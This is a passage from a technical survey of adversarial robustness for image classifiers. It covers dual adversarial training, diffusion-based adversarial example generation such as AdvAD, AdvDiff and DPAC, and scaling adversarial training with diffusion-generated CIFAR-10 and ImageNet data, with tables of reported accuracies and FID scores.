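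Other checks are more reassuring. Accuracy fell to 30.63% at 16/255 and 2.29% at 32/255, and averaging gradients over random draws made the attack no stronger at 8/255. Adversarial images made against a different network reduced accuracy to 39.06%, which would be worrying at 8/255 because direct attacks should do more damage than transferred ones. The supplement gives no budget for this test, but it was probably larger than 8/255, since TRADES scored 22.57% in it and 56.10% under direct PGD at 8/255.

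### Dual adversarial training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, dropped Langevin sampling and replaced the unstable loss. They turn the marginal energy into a probability that an image is real, s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x))), and train it with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a two-way choice:

−log s(real image) − log(1 − s(generated image)).

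The gradient has the same two parts as in likelihood training, but the weight on each image shrinks as the network becomes confident about it. A real image with an energy of −5 gets a weight of 0.0067 instead of 1, and so does a generated image with an energy of +5. A stray high-energy sample, which could ruin a joint energy-based model, therefore has almost no effect.

Each training step works as follows:

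1. Run PGD on a training image inside an ℓ2 ball, to raise the classification loss.
2. Take an image from an outside dataset and pick a class y′ at random.
3. Move the outside image through T gradient steps of fixed length that raise f(x)[y′], with no noise and no projection.
4. Add the cross-entropy loss on the image from step 1 to the real-or-generated loss, which compares an ordinary training image with the image from step 3.
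5. Update the weights.

Yin and colleagues call both searches PGD, although the one that generates images has no projection step. For CIFAR-10, the adversarial budget is 0.5, while a generated image can move up to 4 from its starting image at T = 40 (40 steps of length 0.1). For ConvNeXt-L, the most accurate of the ImageNet networks, the ℓ2 budget is 3, while a generated image can move up to 330 (110 steps of length 3).

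| Method | Samples | Starting point | Norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy-based model | Langevin samples | noise or buffer | none |
| Joint energy adversarial training | adversarial examples | training image | ℓ∞ |
| | Langevin samples | noise or buffer | none |
| Energy-based joint distribution adversarial training | adversarial examples | training image | ℓ∞, 8/255 (stated, but no projection in the algorithm) |
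| | Langevin samples | noise or class summary | none |
| Dual adversarial training | adversarial examples | training image | ℓ2, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet |
| | generated images | outside photograph | none |

The outside pictures for CIFAR-10 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was selected from, so they resemble the training data in style. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used 300,000 Open Images photographs whose labels don't overlap with ImageNet's classes.

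Training starts from an adversarially trained classifier. The joint stage then runs for 26 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and about one pass or less on ImageNet. This stage freezes batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch, because the generative loss failed to converge with it switched on. None of the 15 runs, five on each of three datasets, diverged.

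The stability has a theoretical drawback. With perfect optimisation, E(x) would be zero wherever there is data and zero or higher elsewhere. The network would learn which images are possible but not which are common, so it wouldn't be a full model of p(x).

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The budgets are ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ℓ2 3 for ImageNet, except in the last two rows, where the training and the attack both use ℓ∞ 4/255. The ImageNet tests use all 1,000 classes at 256 by 256 pixels.

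| Dataset and network | Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | dual, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| | dual, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | dual, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| | dual, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
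| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | adversarial | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | dual, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| | dual, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | adversarial, ℓ∞ | 78.25% | 59.40% | 44.46 |
| | dual, ℓ∞, T = 110 | 76.58% | 57.94% | 4.11 |

In the main results for ConvNeXt-L, robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rises from 33.38% to 56.40%. The gain comes from matching the training norm to the test, since the baseline trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and the new network trained against ℓ2 ones. When both networks train in ℓ∞, dual adversarial training loses 1.5 points.

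The ℓ2 version of ConvNeXt-L has an FID of 3.29, slightly better than the 3.60 of a well-known diffusion model from 2022. The comparison favors the classifier because its images start as real photographs, while a diffusion model's start as noise. The ConvNeXt-L baseline had its best FID, 44.46, with zero generation steps, so that figure is the score of unmodified Open Images photographs.

We can't rank dual adversarial training against the method of Jiang and colleagues from these CIFAR-10 results, because the 75.75% is for an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 and the 66.12% is for an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

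### Does better generation make a classifier more robust?

Better image generation, as measured by a lower FID, does not make a classifier more robust to attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the original joint energy-based model and JEM++ have nearly equal FIDs, 38.40 and 37.12, but their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are 4.28% and 41.06%. SADA-JEM generates far better images than JEM++, with an FID of 17.38, but is less robust, at 29.63%. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues list a diffusion-based classifier with an FID of 6.05 and a robust accuracy of 13.56%. A standard adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a much worse FID but is three times as robust.

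Those networks differ in many ways, so experiments that switch parts of one method on and off are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues ran such experiments on CIFAR-10 for the JEM++ version of their method.

| Gradients used | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on adversarial images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| The same, plus the adversarial energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
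| The same, plus generated images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

FID improves greatly from the top row to the bottom row, but robust accuracy rises by only 1.65 points. That gain may overstate the effect, since the top-row network collapsed at epoch 41 and the others finished training. Adding generated images to the middle row lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 points.

The top row uses neither energy term, yet it is also more than seven points ahead of the best adversarial training baseline in the same paper. Most of the method's lead must therefore come from something else, such as the five-step search, the training set-up inherited from JEM++ or the evaluation.

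Dual adversarial training shows the same result more clearly. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the generative loss, with gentler data augmentation for that loss, cut FID from 33.04 to 9.07, while robust accuracy went from 75.73% to 75.66%. Putting more weight on the generative loss improved FID to 8.77 and lowered robust accuracy to 75.11%. Putting more weight on classification worsened FID to 10.02 and raised robust accuracy to 75.97%. Longer generation (a larger T) also improved FID but reduced robustness in every setting where Yin and colleagues varied it. Someone who only wants a robust classifier would gain nothing from the generative loss and would lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

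There is better evidence for the reverse, that robust training helps generation. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the generative loss twice, once with adversarial images in the classification loss and once with ordinary ones. The gradients of the logits with respect to the input stayed bounded with adversarial images but grew by orders of magnitude late in training with ordinary ones. Generation follows those gradients, so it benefits when they are smooth.

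Classifiers may not need adversarial examples to learn to generate recognisable images. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images with Gaussian noise added. At a noise level of 8/255, the generated images were hard to recognise, but at 24/255 they showed identifiable cars, birds and ships. They didn't measure how robust these classifiers were. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no defence against adversarial examples, so a classifier can probably learn to generate recognisable images while remaining easy to fool.

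## How can a diffusion model produce an adversarial example inside a norm ball?

Diffusion models generate more realistic images than most classifiers can, so they might also produce more natural-looking adversarial examples. However, a diffusion sampler doesn't enforce the norm bound. It draws from the whole distribution of images it was trained on, so a request for a frog can return any frog, not necessarily one within 8/255 of a given photograph.

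The norm constraint has to act during sampling. Projecting the finished sample onto the ball doesn't work, because two unrelated photographs differ by more than the ball's radius of eight levels at most pixel values. Projection would therefore shift most values of the original image by exactly eight levels towards the sample, in a direction unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. Researchers have instead put a denoiser inside PGD, limited how far the noise estimate can move, or replaced the norm with a learned distribution of similar images.

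### Denoising inside PGD

PGD perturbations look unlike anything in natural images, so a diffusion model can often remove them. The usual procedure, SDEdit, adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and then denoises it, which returns a similar but more natural picture. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, built an attack that survives this cleaning. Write D(x′) for the cleaned version of the current image x′. One attack step of diffusion-based PGD is

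x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, D(x′), y)) ).

The gradient is taken with respect to x′, so it propagates backwards through the classifier and then through every denoising step. D adds fresh noise each time, so repeated runs give different perturbations, but nobody has worked out what distribution they follow.

The main experiments used ImageNet photographs, a budget of ε = 16/255 and ten attack steps of size 2/255. Each attack step included three denoising steps from a shortened schedule of 50. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, those three steps correspond to noise with a standard deviation of about 26 of the 255 levels, well above the budget of 16.

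The method returns two images, and the bound holds for only one of them. The iterate x′ is inside the ball because every attack step ends with a projection. The algorithm never projects the cleaned image D(x′), which is the realistic one. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) ran the released code with its default settings and found that the largest change in an image averaged 63 levels, almost four times 16/255. This measurement must be of the cleaned image, unless the default budget is much larger than the published one. The root-mean-square change was only about 7.5 levels, so a minority of pixels break the bound, probably in fine detail that the denoiser couldn't restore.

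The attack raises the loss at D(x′), but the norm bound applies to x′, which is awkward for adversarial training. Projecting D(x′) onto the norm ball at the end would bound the image, but it could bring back visible artefacts or undo the attack. Xue and colleagues don't test this projection.

Their ℓ2 experiment needs the same caution. They report 100% success with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, this budget would change each value by 0.04 of an intensity level, and rounding to 8-bit values would erase the change. Either the budget uses a different scale or the success rate describes the unprojected image.

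The attack also takes about 10 seconds and 20 GB of graphics memory per image with three denoising steps. A faster version replaces the derivative of D with a constant. The update keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the constant's size doesn't matter, and the algorithm can compute the gradient at D(x′) and apply it directly to x′. This halves the time and reduces the memory to about 4 GB, and the attack still succeeds on 98.8% of images at 8/255.

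### Bounding the noise estimate

Li and colleagues took only the arithmetic of diffusion sampling and left out the trained denoiser. Their method, AdvAD (short for "adversarial attacks in diffusion"), picks some Gaussian noise z₀ and mixes it with the original image x at the highest noise level T:

x_T = a_T·x + σ_T·z₀.

It then works down through the levels with a deterministic sampler known as DDIM. Given a noise estimate ẑₜ, one step is

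xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁·(xₜ − σₜẑₜ)/aₜ + σₜ₋₁ẑₜ.

If ẑₜ equals z₀ at every step, the sampler arrives back at x exactly. AdvAD moves the estimate slightly:

ẑₜ = z₀ − clip( σₜ∇log(1 − p(y | x̂₀)) ).

Here x̂₀ is the current prediction of the final image, and p(y | x̂₀) is the attacked classifier's probability for the correct class. The clipping keeps every entry between −r and r, where r = ε·a_T/σ_T.

The central theorem is that, with this limit on every step, the final image is within ε of x in the ℓ∞ norm, and so is every intermediate prediction x̂₀. The result for the final image has a short proof. Dividing the sampling step by aₜ₋₁ and adding up all the steps gives

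x_adv = x + Σ λₜ(z₀ − ẑₜ), with λₜ = σₜ/aₜ − σₜ₋₁/aₜ₋₁.

The weights λₜ are positive and sum to σ_T/a_T because the intermediate terms cancel. Each entry of z₀ − ẑₜ is at most r in absolute value, so no pixel value can change by more than r·σ_T/a_T = ε. This bound applies to the method's final image, whereas diffusion-based PGD can't guarantee it for its realistic output. Rounding pixel values to whole levels preserves the bound because the budget of 8/255 is a whole number of levels.

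The same formula shows that AdvAD is gradient ascent in many tiny steps rather than sampling. Each difference z₀ − ẑₜ is a clipped gradient at x̂₀, and z₀ also cancels out of x̂₀, so two runs with different starting noise give the same adversarial example, apart from numerical error. A classifier trained on AdvAD examples would therefore get only one perturbation per image for any given weights. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues with T = 1,000 and ε = 8/255, the first step can change a pixel value by at most 0.08 levels, and the first half of the steps accounts for 98% of the budget.

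AdvAD also stops pushing once it has fooled the classifier. Its gradient can be rewritten as

∇log(1 − p) = (p/(1 − p)) · ∇(−log p),

which is the usual cross-entropy gradient times p/(1 − p). The factor is 9 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 0.01 when that probability has fallen to 0.01. Perturbations therefore end up just past the decision boundary. Against a ResNet-50 with a budget of eight levels, the largest change averaged only 2.6 levels. That suits an attack meant to be invisible but not the inner maximisation, because AdvAD leaves most of the ball unused.

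### A diffusion model fitted to one image

The product of a victim distribution and a distance distribution, introduced earlier with Langevin sampling, also has a diffusion version. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on the single image they want to attack. The fine-tuned model generates variations of that image and serves as the distance distribution.

The victim distribution needs a classifier's opinion of the image, but during denoising the image is still noisy and an ordinary classifier has only seen clean ones. Tweedie's formula supplies an estimate of the clean image:

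x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜẑ(xₜ, t))/aₜ.

At high noise, a general diffusion model's estimate of the clean image is a blur of many possible images. A model fitted to one image should give a less blurred estimate, because the possible images resemble each other.

The sampler spreads the victim distribution evenly over the T denoising steps by raising it to the power 1/T in each. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik prove that each step is then approximately an ordinary denoising step with a shifted mean:

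new mean = old mean + (c/T)·V·g,

where V is the variance of the noise in that step, c is the strength of the attack, and g is the direction that lowers the classifier's loss for the target class at x̂₀. The result relies on a linear approximation, and the algorithm makes a further one by computing g at xₜ instead of at the mean.

This method does not limit the distance from the original image in any norm. The label is also less reliable. In a related MNIST experiment, which used an energy-based model instead of a diffusion model, the researchers tuned every attack until about 90% of its images still showed the original digit. Five annotators recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the energy-based method's images. That is a good result for an unbounded attack, but a training set built this way would have the wrong label on roughly one image in fourteen.

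### Guidance with no bound at all

Other methods drop the original image, or keep only parts of it. AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, introduced, generates a new picture of class y and steers it towards a wrong class y′ as it forms. After each ordinary denoising step it adds

s·V·∇log p(y′ | xₜ₋₁),

where s sets the strength of the guidance and V is again the variance of the step's noise. In this formula the classifier looks at the noisy image itself, so the gradient is of little use early on. AdvDiff applies it only towards the end of denoising. It also computes a gradient at the finished picture, adds it to the starting noise and generates again, up to five times for ImageNet and ten for MNIST.

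These pictures are called "unrestricted" adversarial examples because there is no original photograph, and so no norm ball around it. The only reason to trust the label y is that the diffusion model was generating that class. Twenty people checked MNIST pictures for any that showed a digit other than the intended one. They flagged 102 of 1,000 from AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 from an older method based on a generative adversarial network, a different kind of image generator.

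Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, used the same guidance and added an optional reference photograph. A saliency map m, with values from 0 to 1, marks the regions of the photograph that the classifier relies on. After each denoising step the sampler mixes the two images:

xₜ₋₁ ← (1 − m)·xₜ₋₁ + m·(the reference image with noise at level t − 1).

The final pixels match the reference where m is 1 and can take any value where m is 0, so ScoreAdv keeps the main object recognisable without limiting the largest change.

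### How guidance pulls samples off the data distribution

Strong guidance makes generated images look worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, analysed this by treating guidance as an extra push u on the sampler at every moment. They compared the distribution of whole sampling paths with and without the push. For continuous-time sampling, a standard result called Girsanov's theorem gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

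KL = ½ · average of the total of ‖u‖² along the path.

For a fixed set of paths, doubling the guidance quadruples the path divergence. The divergence between the final images can't exceed the path divergence, which also gives an upper bound on FID under further assumptions.

The direction of the push also matters, because the score s points towards more probable images. A push along or against s changes how probable the sample is, but a push at right angles to s leaves the probability density unchanged to first order. For example, if the push is u = (3, 4) and s = (0, 2), the part of u along s is (0, 4) and the part at right angles is (3, 0). The proposed method, distribution-preserving adversarial control (DPAC), removes the part along s and rescales the rest to a set length η.

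The projection only approximately preserves the distribution. Preserving it exactly requires ∇·u + u·s = 0 everywhere, where ∇·u measures whether the push spreads samples apart or bunches them together. The projection makes u·s zero but ignores ∇·u. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the exact projection is intractable.

The DPAC paper compares DPAC with its own version of AdvDiff's guidance on 100 ImageNet classes. At the highest guidance strength, FID was 69.37 for AdvDiff and 44.89 for DPAC, a gap the paper attributes to the projection. It also reports that DPAC uses about 66% less "energy" (total squared guidance).

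Guidance acted only in the last 40 of 200 denoising steps, and the energy figures suggest a different explanation: AdvDiff ran at full strength for all 40 steps, while DPAC ramped up gradually. The paper describes a ramp but doesn't limit it to DPAC. If the push at each step has constant length η, the squared lengths add up to 40η², which matches all five energies reported for AdvDiff. If the length instead rises linearly from 0 to η, the total is 13.504η², which matches all five energies reported for DPAC. Both matches leave out the factor of ½ in the paper's definition. The table lists all ten runs in order of energy.

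| Energy | Method | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | DPAC | 50.1% | 35.74 |
| 10 | AdvDiff | 97.1% | 35.35 |
| 13.5 | DPAC | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 40 | AdvDiff | 100.0% | 34.98 |
| 54 | DPAC | 100.0% | 33.90 |
| 160 | AdvDiff | 100.0% | 34.66 |
| 338 | DPAC | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 1,000 | AdvDiff | 100.0% | 39.90 |
| 1,350 | DPAC | 99.6% | 44.89 |
| 4,000 | AdvDiff | 100.0% | 69.37 |

At energies of 160 and above, FID rises steadily for every method. Total guidance is enough to explain the collapse, as the theory predicts, and the projection has no clear effect. Below 160, DPAC's FIDs are at most about a point better than those of neighbouring runs, and FID is noisy with only 1,300 images per run. A weak effect wouldn't be surprising, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the projection may have little to remove.

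Even a perfect version of DPAC wouldn't keep a sample inside a norm ball. DPAC is designed to keep samples typical of the data as a whole, and a typical image of a frog can be far from a particular frog photograph.

### Realism and transfer

Li and colleagues ran several attacks against a ResNet-50, using the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images for each. "Largest change" is the average ℓ∞ norm of the change to an image, in pixel levels out of 255.

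| Attack | Success | Largest change | ℓ2 length | FID | Time for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.6% | 8 | 8.17 | 35.25 | 25 s |
| Diffusion-based PGD | 92.1% | 63 | 11.43 | 22.18 | 6,057 s |
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 99.7% | 2.6 | 1.06 | 2.42 | 2,201 s |

Diffusion-based PGD has a better FID than PGD even though it changes the images more, which supports the claim that denoising makes perturbations look natural. AdvAD's very low FID is easier to explain, because it barely alters the images. A variant, AdvAD-X, reduces the largest change to about half a pixel intensity level. Rounding would erase much of that change, so the researchers fed the classifier unrounded pixel values.

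Human judgements of how realistic these images look are mixed. Xue and colleagues showed 87 people ten sets of images, each containing an original, a PGD example and a cleaned image from diffusion-based PGD. People picked the cleaned image as realistic more often than the PGD example. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik set a harder test, in which annotators saw an original next to its altered version and had to say which one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, annotators would be wrong half the time. They were wrong in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on the attack strength, compared with 16.9% for the best of four older methods, which mostly change colours. This test measures whether people notice the editing, and doesn't check that the label is still right.

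AdvDiff's guidance raised the FID of its diffusion model from 12.3 to 16.2. A version that pushes samples away from the correct class without targeting a specific wrong one raised it to 22.8.

Several papers also report that diffusion-based examples resist purification, a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. Xue and colleagues found that, after purification, a ResNet-50 misclassified 35% of PGD examples and 88% of the iterates x′ from their method. But the purifier was SDEdit, which their attack had optimised against, so a large advantage was likely. The advantage was smaller on four other networks. On a ResNet-101, for example, the error rates were 18% for PGD and 38% for their method.

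The other common measure is transfer, the share of examples that also fool networks the attack never used. At 16/255, both outputs of diffusion-based PGD transferred from a ResNet-50 to four other networks better than PGD examples did. The fair comparison is with x′, which obeys the same bound as PGD. AdvAD with 1,000 steps fooled three other networks only 15% to 23% of the time, compared with 36% to 41% for PGD. A ten-step version, with perturbations nearly as long as PGD's, reached 38% to 44%, so transfer in these tests depends heavily on perturbation size.

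Unbounded attacks therefore have an advantage, and their transfer rates are weak evidence of what is possible inside a norm ball. Huang and Tang report that ScoreAdv examples made against a ResNet-50 fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.8% for PGD. The method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik averaged 51.6% to 59.6% over a different set of networks and defences. Reported rates also vary a lot between papers. For transfer from a ResNet-50 to Inception v3, Dai and colleagues give 14.9% for AdvDiff and 42.7% for its untargeted version, while Huang and Tang list AdvDiff at 47.2%.

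### Training on diffusion-drawn examples

Almost all of this work measures how well the images fool an already trained classifier, which doesn't show that they are good to train on. An image that transfers well, looks natural or survives purification may still be a worse training example than the one PGD finds, particularly if its label is wrong or its loss is far below the maximum in the ball. No published experiment appears to have compared PGD training with training on diffusion-generated examples kept inside a norm ball.

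The closest experiment is a small one in an appendix by Dai and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST with 1,000 AdvDiff images per class and compared it with ordinary training and PGD training. The last two columns give accuracy under attack.

| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD | AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| AdvDiff pictures | 99.2% | 16.8% | about 32% |
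| PGD examples | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

Each kind of training helped most against its own attack. Training on AdvDiff images gave some robustness to PGD without lowering ordinary accuracy, but only about a fifth as much as PGD training gave. Even against AdvDiff, the AdvDiff-trained classifier failed about two times in three. Dai and colleagues suggest that training can't cover all the possible images because there are endlessly many.

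This is weak evidence on bounded samples, because AdvDiff has no norm bound. The set of images also seems to have been fixed, whereas adversarial training generates new ones as the weights change. Going by the user study, about a tenth of the labels were wrong. The PGD budget is also unclear. The paper gives 8/255 for its norm-bounded attacks, but MNIST classifiers usually withstand such a small change fairly well, so an accuracy of 0.7% suggests a larger budget.

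Zhang, Zhang and Wischik propose training on their samples as a defence but don't try it. They warn that training data far from the original distribution tends to lower ordinary accuracy. Their method would also need a separate fine-tuned diffusion model for every training image.

Researchers who use diffusion models to train robust classifiers mostly use them to generate extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes another use, aligning the classifier with a diffusion model's internal representations during adversarial training, which improved results consistently across datasets. In both cases, PGD still generates the perturbations.

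One likely reason is that diffusion-based PGD is slow. In the timings above, it took about 240 times as long as PGD, which would stretch a one-day training run to more than six months. Ten-step AdvAD would be far faster, since it needs about as many gradient computations as PGD, and it would keep its guarantee. But AdvAD is deterministic, so training on it would test a different search rule and would not show whether drawing perturbations from a distribution helps.

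## How much robustness comes from perturbing images that a diffusion model generated?

Diffusion models have improved robust accuracy far more by supplying training images than by supplying perturbations. The strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers train mostly on generated images, and ordinary PGD still computes the perturbations.

### The recipe

Most later work follows Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. For CIFAR-10 their procedure is:

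1. Take a diffusion model that has learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and no others.
2. Generate images class by class with 20 denoising steps, and label each with the class requested.
3. For a set of one million, generate five million and keep the fifth of each class that an ordinary classifier scores highest. Larger sets skip this filter.
4. Fill each batch with 20% to 30% real images and the rest with generated ones.
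5. Perturb every image with ten PGD attack steps of size 2/255 inside the 8/255 ball, and train with the TRADES loss.

With 50 million generated images, a WideResNet with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width (WRN-70-16) reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% accuracy on unaltered images. The previous best robust accuracy without outside photographs was 66.11%, from the same architecture and 100 million images made by the older diffusion model of Ho and colleagues. The new robust accuracy was 84.86% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a 2020 WRN-70-16 trained without added images at 57.14%, although its training differed in other ways.

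### Why more images reduce robust overfitting

In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then falls, even as the loss on perturbed training images approaches zero. This is called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, continuing for longer rarely hurts. Wang and colleagues measured robust overfitting by training a smaller network, WRN-28-10, for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last epochs.

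| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Researchers still debate the cause, but a common explanation is that 50,000 images are too few for robust learning. An epoch here means 50,000 images regardless of the generated set's size, so every run processes 20 million. Without generated images, the network trains on each photograph 400 times and can learn the right answer for that photograph and its norm ball without learning anything that generalises to new photographs. With a million generated images and a 30% share of real ones, it trains on each photograph 120 times and each generated image about 14 times, which makes memorising them all much harder.

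The gains flatten after about 500,000 images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network being too small to use more. The length of the run must also matter, because a 400-epoch run can use only 14 million generated images, leaving most of a 50-million set unused. When they extended training on 20 million images from 400 to 2,400 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 made even the best epoch slightly worse.

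A generator can help even though it has learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, presumably because it generalises from them better than adversarial training does and its samples pass some of that on. Once the classifier has generated images to train on, including the photographs adds little robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the proportion of generated images while training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Under PGD with 40 attack steps, robust accuracy was 56.85% with photographs only, 71.29% with half of each, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with generated images only.

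Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, offer a less flattering explanation. They found that large generated sets contain near-duplicates of test images, as measured by a network's internal features, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on roughly the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set gave robustness comparable to training on the full set. The generator never saw the test set, so this isn't leakage in the usual sense, and selecting that 1% requires access to the test set. But the results suggest that the gains depend on test images coming from the same narrow source as the training images, so they could be smaller for photographs from elsewhere.

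### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how robustness depends on the size of the network and the number of images. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. B and E also depend on image quality, measured by FID.

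With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images. When the images are high quality, it is best to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate, so ten times the computation should go toward a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. By this rule, the network that held the record in 2023 was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and gained almost a point. Their best result took much more computation, with 500 million training samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and some real ones.

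| Network | Training samples | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | same computation as above | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 100 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 100 million | 94.75% | 72.17% |
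| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 500 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last three rows are vision transformers, and their sample counts assume the same 50,000-image epoch. Earlier attempts to make transformers robust on CIFAR-10 failed to match WideResNets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on too little data. Their 74.97% is the highest credible CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 so far, and the same network reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100. It used only the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues released, so most of the improvement came from the architecture and training five times as long.

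In April 2026, RobustBench did not list this transformer and still ranked the 73.71% network first. All of the top ten entries rely on generated images, directly or through a network they build on. The leaderboard also records specially adapted attacks, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. For example, the second-placed entry modifies the first-placed network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack designed for the modification.

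Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images, partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude can't be precise, and their formula describes only WideResNets. The transformer results suggest that a better architecture can shift the predicted curve. Still, going from 100 million to 500 million samples improved the larger transformer by only 2.8 points, the kind of slow progress the formula predicts.

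### Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model's features

A diffusion model's internal features might also help a classifier, since removing noise from an image requires some knowledge of what the image shows. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) froze a diffusion model and trained a small classifier on its features, with no adversarial training. One version had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% on CIFAR-10. But that version adds random noise to every input, which can mislead gradient-based attacks. When Huang, Chen and Lin averaged the gradient over many noise draws, robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

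Those three researchers had a different use for the features. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, they add a second goal to the recipe of Wang and colleagues. For each training image x with label y:

1. PGD produces the adversarial example x̂, and the classifier computes its features h(x̂).
2. A small trainable network, the projection head g, maps h(x̂) to the size of the diffusion model's features.
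3. The frozen diffusion model receives the clean image with a little noise added, and the label, and computes its own features d(x, y).
4. The training loss becomes

total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · cos( g(h(x̂)), d(x, y) ).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising this loss makes the features of the attacked image more similar to the diffusion model's features for the clean image. With λ = 1.2, a cosine of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.6. After training, the projection head and the diffusion model are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before. Training takes only about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet, because PGD's attack steps take up most of the training time.

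The gains under AutoAttack are consistent but small once there are generated images. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
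| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 35.72% | 36.27% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

These differences are probably real, because the aligned CIFAR-10 networks varied by 0.2 points or less between runs, as did the one-million-image baseline when Wang and colleagues repeated it. But such differences are also easy to get in other ways. At one million images, training the baseline for twice as long gave 63.96%, and at 20 million, a modified loss function from another group gave 67.75%.

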